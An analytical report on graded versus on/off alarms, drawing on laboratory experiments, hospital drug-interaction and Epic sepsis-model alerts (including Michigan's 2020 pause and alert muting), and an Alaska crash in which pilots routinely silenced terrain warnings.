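An earlier experiment with 60 participants in the same simulated plant shows how people use the alarm levels when they can check the containers themselves. Half of the participants could click to see a picture of the container's contents. A good container had 15 green marks and a faulty one had 16, so anyone who counted carefully could be certain whether the container was faulty.

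Participants who could not check the containers responded to about 70% of on/off alarms. With a three-level system, they responded to 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings. Wiczorek and colleagues interpret this as a cry-wolf effect that shifted to the warnings, where ignoring an alert is more often the right decision. A false warning may also damage trust less than a false alarm, because saying that a container is "possibly" faulty isn't really wrong if it turns out to be fine. However, about half of the faulty containers triggered only a warning, and participants who could not check them let most of them pass.

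When participants could check, those with the on/off alarm checked 92% of its alarms and acted directly on 1%. Those with the three-level alarm treated yellow warnings the same way but acted directly on 63% of red alarms. This works out at about 54 checks per 100 containers with the three-level alarm, compared with 63 with the on/off alarm. Checking removed the difference in accuracy between the two alarms, because nearly everyone who checked got the right answer. The groups with the three-level alarm completed more orders whether or not they could check.

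Graded alarms mainly saved time when people could check them easily, and mostly reduced needless repairs when they couldn't. The time saving is less certain, since the experiment with 44 students found no gain in ordering. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that there was less time to save because their on/off group responded to fewer alarms than the earlier on/off group (about 55%, compared with 70%).

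### A stricter on/off alarm

Students with the four-level alarm mostly treated it like an on/off alarm, usually acting on red and amber and ignoring yellow and green. An on/off alarm with a higher threshold might therefore do just as well. A further Berlin experiment with 60 students, one of whom had missing data, tested this by comparing the three-level and four-level alarms with two on/off alarms. One on/off alarm had the usual low threshold. The other sounded only at the level where the four-level alarm turned amber, so 69% of its alarms were real.

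The stricter on/off alarm worked best. By design it stayed silent for about a quarter of the faulty containers, more than any other alarm, yet its users missed significantly fewer faulty containers than any other group because they acted on every alarm. People with the low-threshold alarm ignored so many alarms that they missed more faulty containers this way than the stricter alarm failed to flag. Users of the stricter alarm were also the best at telling faulty containers from good ones (measured by d′). The four-level group did significantly better than the low-threshold group on that measure, but the three-level group did not. The differences in needless repairs were just short of significance, and the groups did equally well at ordering.

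The best argument against adding levels to an alarm that sounds too often is probably that raising the threshold is simpler and, at least in this plant, gave better results.

However, everyone in the strict group had the same score, because all of them followed the alarm every time. Connecting the detector directly to the repair button would have produced the same score, since people had no way to check a container and so had nothing to add. Where people can check, a stricter alarm hides weaker cases that someone with time to look might have caught. Designers are also reluctant to make an alarm miss events on purpose, since they may be held responsible for them. A four-level alarm keeps the weak cases visible, even if most users ignore them.

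### Experiments that found no benefit

Wickens and Colcombe compared an on/off cockpit traffic alert with a three-level one in two experiments, each with a different group of twelve student pilots. Each pilot used both kinds of alert. The three-level alert gave its strongest signal only for aircraft that would pass within 3 miles, which counted as a conflict. It gave a middle signal, an amber border or the spoken words "traffic traffic", for aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, where it was hard to tell a conflict from a near miss.

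In the first experiment, pilots using the three-level alert responded faster to conflicts when tracking was easy but more slowly when it was hard. Their tracking was about 7% worse overall, mostly because of the coloured border. In the second experiment, where the alert produced more false alarms, the coloured three-level alert again slowed responses when tracking was hard. Pilots using three levels also spotted conflicts less accurately when tracking was hard. Neither experiment found a general advantage for the three-level alert.

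Colcombe's dissertation, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (2006), reports four experiments with the same kind of traffic display. In some of them, people had to remember things instead of tracking a target. Lowering the alert threshold hurt performance on the other task, and three-level alerts did not make up for that harm. The dissertation and the later article probably share some data, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings.

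In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested a much better aid, which was right 93% of the time. Participants saw a square of random blue and orange dots and had to decide which colour was more common, when the odds for each dot were only 52 to 48. In two of the three experiments, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the other, it gave only the colour.

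The aid improved people's d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with numbers and by 0.55 in the one without, so participants seem to have ignored the numbers. They used the aid poorly in general, and did slightly worse than if the better of the two, participant or aid (usually the aid), had decided every case.

One likely reason is that the numbers were hard to interpret. Participants knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not how much more likely. The aid had a d′ of 3, so if blue and orange squares are equally common, the chance that it is right is

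P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3x))

where x is the number on the screen. An x of 2.14 means the aid is almost certainly right (99.8%), and an x of 0.3 means it has a 71% chance. Someone who sees only "0.3" has no way to work this out. A display of "71%" might have worked better, but the experiments didn't test one.

There was also little to gain from the numbers, since Bartlett and McCarley calculated that an ideal user's d′ would be only about 0.3 higher with them than with the colour alone. Their comparison of the first two experiments was too imprecise to detect a difference much smaller than that. In that comparison, d′ was 0.07 higher with the colour-only aid, with a 95% range from 0.27 lower to 0.41 higher.

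They also list the Berlin experiment with 44 students among those that found no benefit from graded alarms. That is misleading, because both groups with graded alarms made significantly fewer wrong decisions. The only measures that showed no benefit were misses and ordering chemicals.

### What separates the studies

The clearest difference is how much the levels told people. In Berlin, 43% of on/off alarms were real but 88% of red ones were, so the colour red was valuable information. The event counts that Wickens and Colcombe give for their alerts show almost no such difference:

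| | On/off alarms that were real | Top-level alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, three levels | 43% | 88% |
| Cockpit, first experiment | 78% | 81% |
| Cockpit, second experiment | 72% | 71% |

In the second cockpit experiment, the top level was no more trustworthy than the ordinary alarm. Pilots had to learn an extra signal and gained very little from it, so it isn't surprising that they did no better. The middle level differed in that about half of its alerts were real, but pilots who could already see the traffic on the display may not have needed an amber border to know that a case was close.

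The base rate, or how common real events are, explains much of this. About half of the cockpit encounters were real conflicts, so grading the alarms could add little, whereas only 30% of the Berlin containers were faulty. In another experiment, which simulated a flight, the probability of an engine malfunction was either 10% or 90%, and a likelihood alarm improved accuracy mainly at 10%. Dangerous events are usually much rarer than that outside the laboratory, which suggests that graded alarms could be more useful in practice than in most of these tests. This remains uncertain, though, because a detector may have trouble producing a trustworthy top level when real events are extremely rare.

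Access to the raw data matters too. The Berlin groups who could not check the raw data had only the alarm to rely on, so any extra information in it was valuable. Pilots could see the aircraft and Bartlett and McCarley's participants could see the dots, so they had to combine their own evidence with the alarm level, which is harder than deciding whether to trust a colour. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Berlin participants who could check also completed more orders with three levels.

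The effect of workload is less clear. Sorkin and colleagues found that graded alarms helped only when tracking was difficult, whereas Wickens and Colcombe found that they did harm in that condition. Both findings make sense if reading an alarm's level takes a little effort. The level then helps a busy person if it saves more effort than it takes, for example by making a check unnecessary, and otherwise adds to the workload. The disagreement could also be due to chance, since one study had only four people and the other had only twelve in each experiment.

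The number of levels seems to matter least. In 1991 Shurtleff compared an on/off aid with aids of four, six and eight levels in a task where people identified shapes as friend or foe. The four-level and eight-level aids were better than the on/off aid, but no graded aid was better than another. In the Berlin experiment with 44 students, however, four levels were better than three. The fourth level let people separate the warnings worth acting on from the rest. A better-placed second threshold might have done this equally well.

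### Graded drug alerts in hospitals

Drug-interaction alerts warn prescribers that two drugs may be dangerous together. Many hospitals have too many of these alerts. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, report that clinicians override more than 90% of them. One remedy is to sort the alerts into tiers by severity. Severity differs from likelihood, since an interaction can be deadly in some patients and still be very unlikely to harm the patient being treated.

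The best-known field test, *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), retrospectively compared the alerts that inpatient staff received in 2004 at two hospitals, one that tiered alerts by severity and one that didn't. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other, according to the review *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*.

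The gap is enormous, but we can't attribute all of it to the tiers. The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so they may have differed in their patients, prescribing habits, screen design and the number of alerts staff saw each day. A before-and-after comparison at one hospital, or random assignment of wards, would have removed some of these differences. An acceptance rate of exactly 100% may also mean that the software didn't let clinicians continue with the order, in which case we couldn't use the figure to judge whether a severity label makes people more attentive. Acceptance is also only an indirect measure of benefit, because a doctor who accepts a pointless alert may withhold a useful drug.

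Other hospital data are much less favourable. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examines 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category at a large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Most overrides were probably justified, since pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for about half of the alerts. The software also didn't use patient data such as ECG measurements that show whether a drug is likely to disturb the heart's rhythm. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes another study, in which clinicians using electronic prescribing were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

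These results fit the laboratory evidence quite well. People follow a top tier that is usually right and learn to ignore one that isn't, whatever its label. Hospitals may struggle to make the top tier accurate because the companies that supply the interaction lists don't know the individual patient, according to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. The experts consulted for the paper supported tiers, but the literature it reviewed showed no agreement on how many there should be.

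### Graded alarms on an aid that has begun to fail

In all of the laboratory experiments, each alarm level kept the same meaning throughout. When an aid is failing, its levels may no longer be calibrated, meaning that they are not right as often as users have learned to expect. If a red alarm used to be right 88% of the time and is now right 50% of the time, people who act on red without checking will make many more mistakes.

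The Berlin plant can serve as an example of what different faults would do. Suppose that users keep the habits they had with a working aid. They respond to 56% of on/off alarms or, with three levels, to every red alarm and 23% of yellow warnings. A fault then changes the detector's scores, and nobody notices for the next 100 containers. In the standard model with two bell curves, the approximate errors are:

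| State of the detector | On/off: needless repairs | On/off: missed | Three levels: needless repairs | Three levels: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 22 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| All scores one standard deviation too high | 34 | 13 | 25 | 5 |
| All scores one standard deviation too low | 8 | 17 | 3 | 22 |
| Scores unrelated to the real state | 27 | 19 | 20 | 22 |

With the alarm switched off and no other information, the best policy under the experiment's scoring is still to repair nothing and miss 30.

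The graded alarm keeps its advantage when scores drift upwards. Red alarms more than double in number and only 63% of them are real, but that share is still well above the base rate. Many faulty containers that used to get a yellow warning now get a red one, so users miss fewer of them.

A downward drift is more dangerous for the graded alarm. Most of the faulty containers it still detects now trigger only a yellow warning, which users have learned from experience to ignore, although it is right 60% of the time after the fault. They miss 22 faulty containers, compared with 17 for users of the on/off alarm. Both groups make about 25 errors in total, so the graded alarm no longer has an advantage, and most of its users' errors are misses, the more serious kind. If someone notices the drift, it is easy to fix by lowering the thresholds, because the ranking of the containers is still sound.

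If the scores are no longer related to the real state of the containers, both alarms produce more errors than repairing nothing. No arrangement of levels can help, because a red alarm is then no more likely to be right than a yellow one. Switching the alarm off is better, unless misses are so serious that repairing containers at random would be worthwhile.

Someone therefore has to check the levels after a fault, which is slower than checking an on/off alarm because each level needs its own sample. Collecting 40 cases from an on/off alarm takes 40 alarms. Only 16 of every 68 alerts from the three-level Berlin alarm were red, so collecting 40 red ones would take about 170 alerts. Until then, users are probably safer if they check red and yellow alerts alike. They lose the time the levels used to save, and they can only do this if they have the raw data and enough time to look at it.

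## Hospital alerts switched off: sepsis and drug-interaction warnings

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital were getting so many sepsis alerts that the hospital stopped showing them. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, a prediction tool supplied with Epic Systems' patient-record software and used by hundreds of American hospitals. For the staff, the tool was completely switched off, although the software apparently kept calculating scores in the background.

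### From patient record to alert

Michigan used the first version of the model, a logistic regression. It multiplies each item in the patient's record, such as a vital sign or laboratory result, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. The software updates the score several times an hour. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, describing the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

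At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. A hospital committee chose that threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). A threshold this low makes many false alarms unavoidable. If Singh's interpretation of the score is correct, a patient who just reaches 6 has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time.

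Epic developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters and used billing codes to identify which patients had sepsis. Andrew Wong, a Michigan researcher, says billing codes are notoriously inaccurate (MedCity News, *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find*, 2021). He thinks the model was trained to predict which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, who are not always the patients who develop it.

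### More alerts from fewer patients

The pause came between three and four weeks after Michigan admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Singh says nurses were reporting alerts at levels that "felt untenable". *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined alert counts at four health systems, including Michigan's, to see whether the counts matched these reports. It used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

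| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

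*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter Singh co-signed, attributes the "spurious" Michigan alerts to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives. The letter explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If a model treats fever as a sign of bacterial infection, a feverish COVID-19 patient will get a high score too. Dataset shift can also cause too many alerts without any new disease. Many models treat a doctor's order for a test as a sign of risk, so scores can rise when a hospital makes that test routine, even if its patients are no sicker.

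The 24-hospital figures don't show whether the model had become less accurate, because Wong and colleagues didn't check how many alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day, many of which could have been correct. More than a quarter of the people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and an accurate model should produce more alerts when patients are that ill.

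A higher threshold would have helped if all scores had drifted upwards, but it would have helped little if COVID-19 patients without sepsis were scoring as high as patients with it. The hospital could have found out which was happening by reviewing the records behind a sample of alerts from before and after the change, but it had very little time.

Even the correct alerts may have been nuisance alerts. Most hospitals designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, so an alert about a patient with severe COVID-19 could prompt the wrong treatment or give a nurse no new information.

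### What the pause may have cost

The best evidence on what the staff lost comes from before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 Michigan patients, who had 38,455 hospitalisations. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations, or 7%.

The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, while Epic reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the model with two bell curves, an AUC of 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, roughly half that of an aid that is right in 70% of cases when events and non-events are equally common.

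At Michigan's threshold, the model produced alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 people). About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). Because sepsis is rare, the model's reliability still works out at about 80%, so anyone applying the 70% rule would have kept the alerts on.

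Staff also recognised many of these patients without help. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but clinicians had missed only 183 of them. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The study covered about 45 weeks, so switching off the alerts in normal times would have lost about four useful warnings a week.

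Four patients a week matters for such a dangerous condition. The model flagged about 38 hospitalisations for each of the 183 patients staff would otherwise have missed. At ten minutes per check, staff would have spent a little over six hours to find each of these patients, which would be worthwhile if the warning reliably led to earlier treatment. But this assumes one check per hospitalisation. If staff had checked every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one case.

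Many of the warnings also came too late to be useful. Kamran and colleagues used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 to test how well the model predicted sepsis before staff had begun to act. They treated the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
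| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only scores before the first treatment or test order | 0.47 | 20% |

Before the first order, the model was no better than chance. Of the patients it flagged at that stage, 5% developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. This comparison may be a little too strict, since a lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the sepsis cases and a doctor can order one without suspecting sepsis. Even so, the result suggests that the paused alerts mostly gave nurses information they already had.

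No study measured what happened to patients during the pause. Measuring its effect would require comparing sepsis deaths and the time to first antibiotics with those at similar hospitals that kept their alerts on. A before-and-after comparison at Michigan would be almost useless, because the pandemic changed the patients, staffing and treatments at the same time. The validation figures also come mostly from ordinary months, and the model may have been more or less useful in April 2020 than it was then.

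The low estimate of harm from pausing applies to this model, not to sepsis alerts in general. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a different system, TREWS, developed by Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors. It cites a prospective trial at several sites that found fewer sepsis deaths and earlier antibiotics with TREWS, so pausing that system could do much more harm.

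### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the validation. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It considered a threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic also said the model might have kept the 183 patients from being overlooked.

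The argument about the threshold is reasonable as far as the number of alerts is concerned. However, 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at all. With a detector this weak, raising the threshold far enough to halve the alerts, from 18% of hospitalisations to 9%, would reduce the share of sepsis patients it catches from 33% to about 20%. The share of alerts that are real would rise only from 12% to about 14%. (These estimates assume the usual two bell curves.)

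Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* describes a 2023 study that found that, at a higher threshold, the model was more accurate than older warning scores but also slower and more likely to miss real cases. Epic replied that this threshold was several points above what most of its customers used and that a lower one would give earlier alerts, which could both be true.

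Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh acknowledged that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but he considered its billing-code definition of sepsis too imprecise to be useful for patients.

Michigan had resumed live alerts from the first version of the model before it introduced the second in November 2024, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version in four health systems after each had tuned it to its own patients, and found AUCs from 0.82, at Michigan, to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, 13% of the flagged patients there had sepsis. That share was about the same with the first version in 2018–19, which caught only 33%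 of cases.

### How muting can hide a real alert

Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts for the same patient. This compromise between keeping every alert and switching them all off can fail badly.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, with its scores hidden from staff. When the researchers judged each hospitalisation by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86. But nurses can't know in advance which score will be the highest, and this method ignores false alerts earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. The researchers therefore also checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. By this measure, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

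They then simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert. The AUC fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

Muting can delay real warnings because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alerts earlier. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 9:00, a nurse finds no sign of sepsis, and alerts are muted until 17:00. At 13:00 the score rises again, this time because sepsis is developing, and the patient meets the criteria at 18:00. The mute cuts the nurse's warning from five hours to one. If the patient had met the criteria by 16:00 instead, there would have been no second alert.

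An eight-hour mute that starts soon after admission covers much of the period in which patients are most likely to develop sepsis. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission. In the first two hours, 13.6% of scores were high enough for an alert, compared with 2–3% later.

The figure of 0.53 probably overstates the harm, though, because the simulation muted further warnings after every alert, including correct ones. If a correct alert at noon has already led a nurse to start treatment, silence that afternoon does no damage, but the analysis may still count it as a failure to warn. The work is also a preprint from one hospital group that used the model without local tuning, and no staff muted any alerts in practice.

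Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute and viewed it more favorably. They recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in all four health systems, but warn that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Their main results don't include how many cases of sepsis the mute would have hidden, so the two studies don't really contradict each other. A mute that ended early if the score kept rising might keep most of the reduction in alerts and lose fewer warnings, but neither study tested one.

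### Other measures short of a pause

Ochsner Health, a hospital group based in Louisiana, combined several milder measures. *Alert to Action* (Fixler, Oliaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ochsner introduced Epic's sepsis model with alerts only for patients at high or very high risk. Ochsner left out intensive care and emergency department patients who had not been admitted, and suppressed alerts for patients already on antibiotics. Nurses who received an alert answered three screening questions, and a "no" to any of them silenced further alerts for 24 hours.

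Over six months in 2022, the number of alerts per inpatient day fell, and the share that led to some action rose from 8.7% to 12.2%. Nurses answered "yes" to all three questions for 237 patients, of whom 182 were already being treated appropriately and 39 were started on the sepsis protocol. These results suggest that the alerts became less burdensome, but they don't show whether the measures were safe, because the paper doesn't report how many sepsis cases had their alerts suppressed by the restrictions. The 24-hour mute was also three times as long as the one in the Boston simulation, although at Ochsner a nurse had to examine the patient's signs first.

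Michigan could perhaps have restricted its alerts by ward, switching them off for COVID-19 patients and keeping them for everyone else. This would have made sense if COVID-19 was causing the extra alerts, and staff could have done it without first working out exactly what was wrong with the scores. Some independent evidence supports restricting the model to less seriously ill patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. But a comparison between hospitals doesn't prove that the same pattern holds between wards.

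Hospitals could also send the alerts to a central team, so that bedside nurses only hear about patients who need attention. In the third week after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged about 57 alerts a day each. At five minutes per alert, one person could have screened a hospital's daily alerts in just under five hours. Large hospitals would have needed more people, and repeated alerts for the same patient would have added to the work. A central team also can't see the patient, so it may call the nurse about many of the same false alarms. Still, using a central team keeps all the warnings while removing most of the interruptions, and it matches Epic's advice that a low threshold suits a rapid response team.

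### Which drug alerts could go

A hospital with too many drug-interaction alerts can switch off the useless ones and leave the rest on, because each alert has its own rule. The sepsis model doesn't offer this choice. The difficulty is agreeing on which alerts are useless. The hospital can also grade alerts by severity, but the benefits are uncertain.

van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked clinicians at a Dutch hospital to choose. They first collected a month of overridden alerts and found 86 different interaction alerts among them. Just 24 of these accounted for 72% of the overrides, so switching off a short list could have spared doctors a great many interruptions. The researchers then showed these 24 alerts to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists, and asked each of them whether the hospital could safely turn them off for everyone.

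Only 13 of the 24 people would have turned off the alert with the most votes for removal. Opinions differed both between and within specialties. Alerts that were overridden more often tended to get more votes for removal, which suggests that override counts are useful for choosing which alerts to review, but not enough to decide which to remove.

People who wanted to turn an alert off often said that they knew the interaction well, that it wasn't serious or that it required no action. Others said that they were already monitoring the effect or had combined the drugs on purpose. Van der Sijs and colleagues question several of these reasons on safety grounds. A hospital-wide switch-off removes the alert for a cardiologist who knows the interaction, but also for a new doctor on another ward who may not. Monitoring is a good reason only if someone does the blood test and reads the result.

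The study recorded opinions, and the hospital didn't test the effect of removing the alerts. Other evidence suggests caution is justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care providers who overrode alerts most often at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers considered 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage, very low blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity.

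That is a much higher share of bad overrides than at the large teaching hospital where pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of overrides. One likely reason is that the Harvard practices had already removed many unimportant alerts, so the remaining ones were more often worth following. If so, overrides are a weaker reason to switch alerts off when the list is shorter. The Harvard sample also came from the heaviest overriders, so it may exaggerate the problem.

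Switching alerts off completely may be suitable for only a few of them. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommends turning off four and refining others in 14 ways, and estimates that this would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts. The Dutch researchers suggested testing clearer wording and alerts that depend on the doctor's specialty or knowledge. They also proposed showing some alerts without interrupting the doctor, provided that staff measure the relevant blood levels and the results stay within safe limits. A doctor who forgot the test would still get the interrupting warning.

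## Terrain warnings silenced by pilots in Alaska

A hospital usually decides for all its staff which alerts to switch off, but in many small airplanes the pilot alone can silence every terrain warning by pressing a button. Pilots in Alaska did this on ordinary flights, and some then flew into mountains with the warnings off. They had a good reason to silence them, because the warnings could sound for most of a flight that was legal and, in clear weather, safe.

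### Where the nuisance alerts came from

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) gets the airplane's position from GPS and compares its predicted path with a database of ground heights. In *Collision with Terrain* (2018), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, describes a unit that evaluates the next minute of the flight path. About a minute before the airplane would reach dangerous terrain, a voice repeats "caution terrain" and an amber lamp comes on. About 30 seconds before, the voice says "pull up" and a red lamp comes on.

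The system also alerts pilots when they fly below a required terrain clearance, a minimum height above the ground. For the Class B system, which small turbine airplanes with six to nine passenger seats had to carry, this minimum was 700 feet en route. (Other criteria apply near airports.) But on daytime flights under visual flight rules, where pilots avoid terrain by looking out of the window, the same airplanes could legally fly as low as 500 feet. A pilot cruising legally at 600 feet under a layer of cloud therefore got continuous alerts.

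*FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* (Head, 2023) explains that engineers first developed terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS) for instrument flight, where being close to terrain always means the airplane has left its proper path. In visual flight, the pilot may be close to the ground on purpose. Whether an alert is a nuisance or vital then depends mostly on whether the pilot can see the mountain, and the system has no information about that.

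### The flight to Togiak

On 2 October 2016, a Cessna 208B operated by Hageland Aviation Services left the village of Quinhagak at about 11:33 with two pilots and one passenger. It flew towards Togiak at about 1,000 feet above sea level, or 500 to 700 feet above the ground. Its last tracking point, at 11:53, showed it at 1,043 feet. About four minutes and nine nautical miles later, it hit a mountain ridge at about 2,300 feet, killing all three people on board.

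The airplane had probably flown into cloud. A second Hageland crew that took off two minutes later on the same route saw fog and changing clouds ahead and turned south around the high ground. The same detour would have added less than five minutes to the first crew's flight.

The system's manufacturer simulated the alerts the airplane would have given with its warnings on. In the simulation, "pull up" warnings sounded continuously for most of the flight, during the low cruise. The flight path for the last four minutes is partly guesswork because nobody knows when the airplane began to climb. The simulation used an assumed path in which the airplane reached 2,300 feet three nautical miles before the ridge. On that path, "caution terrain" began 46 seconds before impact and "pull up" began 36 seconds before impact.

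The NTSB judged that this would have been enough time to escape, and a rough calculation supports it. If the pilots had taken ten seconds to react and then climbed at 1,000 feet a minute, they would have gained more than 400 feet. The peak next to the point of impact was only about 200 feet above it.

The evidence that the crew had silenced the warnings is indirect. The crash destroyed a memory chip that might have shown whether they did. Investigators found the switch in the position that leaves the alerts on, but the impact could have moved it. Hageland's pilots routinely silenced the alerts, and the crew two minutes behind had done so while flying at around 700 feet. Two pilots also seem unlikely to have listened to "pull up" for most of a routine trip. The NTSB concluded that the alerts were likely off for most, if not all, of the flight.

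If the alerts were on at the end, the crew ignored them or reacted too late. A mark on the vertical speed indicator matched a climb of 2,500 feet a minute, so the airplane may have been pulling up steeply when it hit. The crew could have been reacting late to an alert, or they could have had no warning and seen the ridge at the last moment.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape at once when they entered cloud. It found that Hageland contributed by tolerating routine silencing of the alerts and giving poor guidance on switching them back on, as did deficient crew training and deficient Federal Aviation Administration oversight of that training. Switching off the warnings didn't cause the accident by itself, but it removed a defence that could still have prevented it after the other mistakes.

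### What the switch removed and what it left

Pressing the terrain inhibit switch put the TAWS computer on standby. A separate map display, with its own terrain data, went on working.

| Output | With the switch pressed |
|---|---|
| Spoken cautions and warnings | Off |
| Amber caution lamp and red warning lamp | Off |
| White lamp showing that the alerts are inhibited | On |
| Terrain colours and a white terrain flag on the separate map display | Still available |

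The switch had no intermediate setting, so a pilot couldn't silence the voice and keep the lamps, or silence the cautions and keep the more urgent warnings. Neither option would have helped much on this flight, because the simulated low cruise triggered the most urgent warning. A red lamp would have been on for most of the flight, and keeping only the "pull up" messages would have kept the alerts that pilots wanted to stop.

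With the spoken warnings silenced, the map display was effectively the graded assistance that remained. A small picture in its corner showed in red any terrain within five nautical miles that was higher than the airplane or less than 100 feet below it. When investigators flew the same route in a simulator at 2,000 feet, with an older version of the display, the red terrain and the white flag both appeared about 12 nautical miles from Togiak. The crash site was about 10 nautical miles from Togiak. If the crew's display was on and working, it was probably showing the ridge in red, perhaps for longer than the spoken warnings would have lasted.

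The silent map seems to have worked less well than the silent red border in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, probably because pilots flying visually look outside. The map also shows red so often in a mountain valley that pilots have little reason to react to it. The manual described the terrain colours as advisory and not to be used for navigation.

### Why pilots silenced the warnings

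Hageland's chief pilot told the investigators there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet. Cloud often made it impossible to fly visually any higher, and hundreds of other operators had the same minimum. She thought the real fault was that the certification standard for the equipment didn't match the flight rules. Raising Hageland's own minimum would leave that fault in place everywhere else.

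The theory of alarms supports her on one important point. Between 500 and 700 feet, the system sounds whether or not the pilot can see the ground and steer clear of it. The alarm doesn't help anyone tell these cases apart, so its sensitivity (d′) for the danger that matters is close to zero in that band. If the simulated alerts had sounded for 15 minutes before the final 46 seconds, only about 5% of the alert time would have concerned the ridge, even though the flight ended in a crash. On a safe flight at the same height, the share would have been zero.

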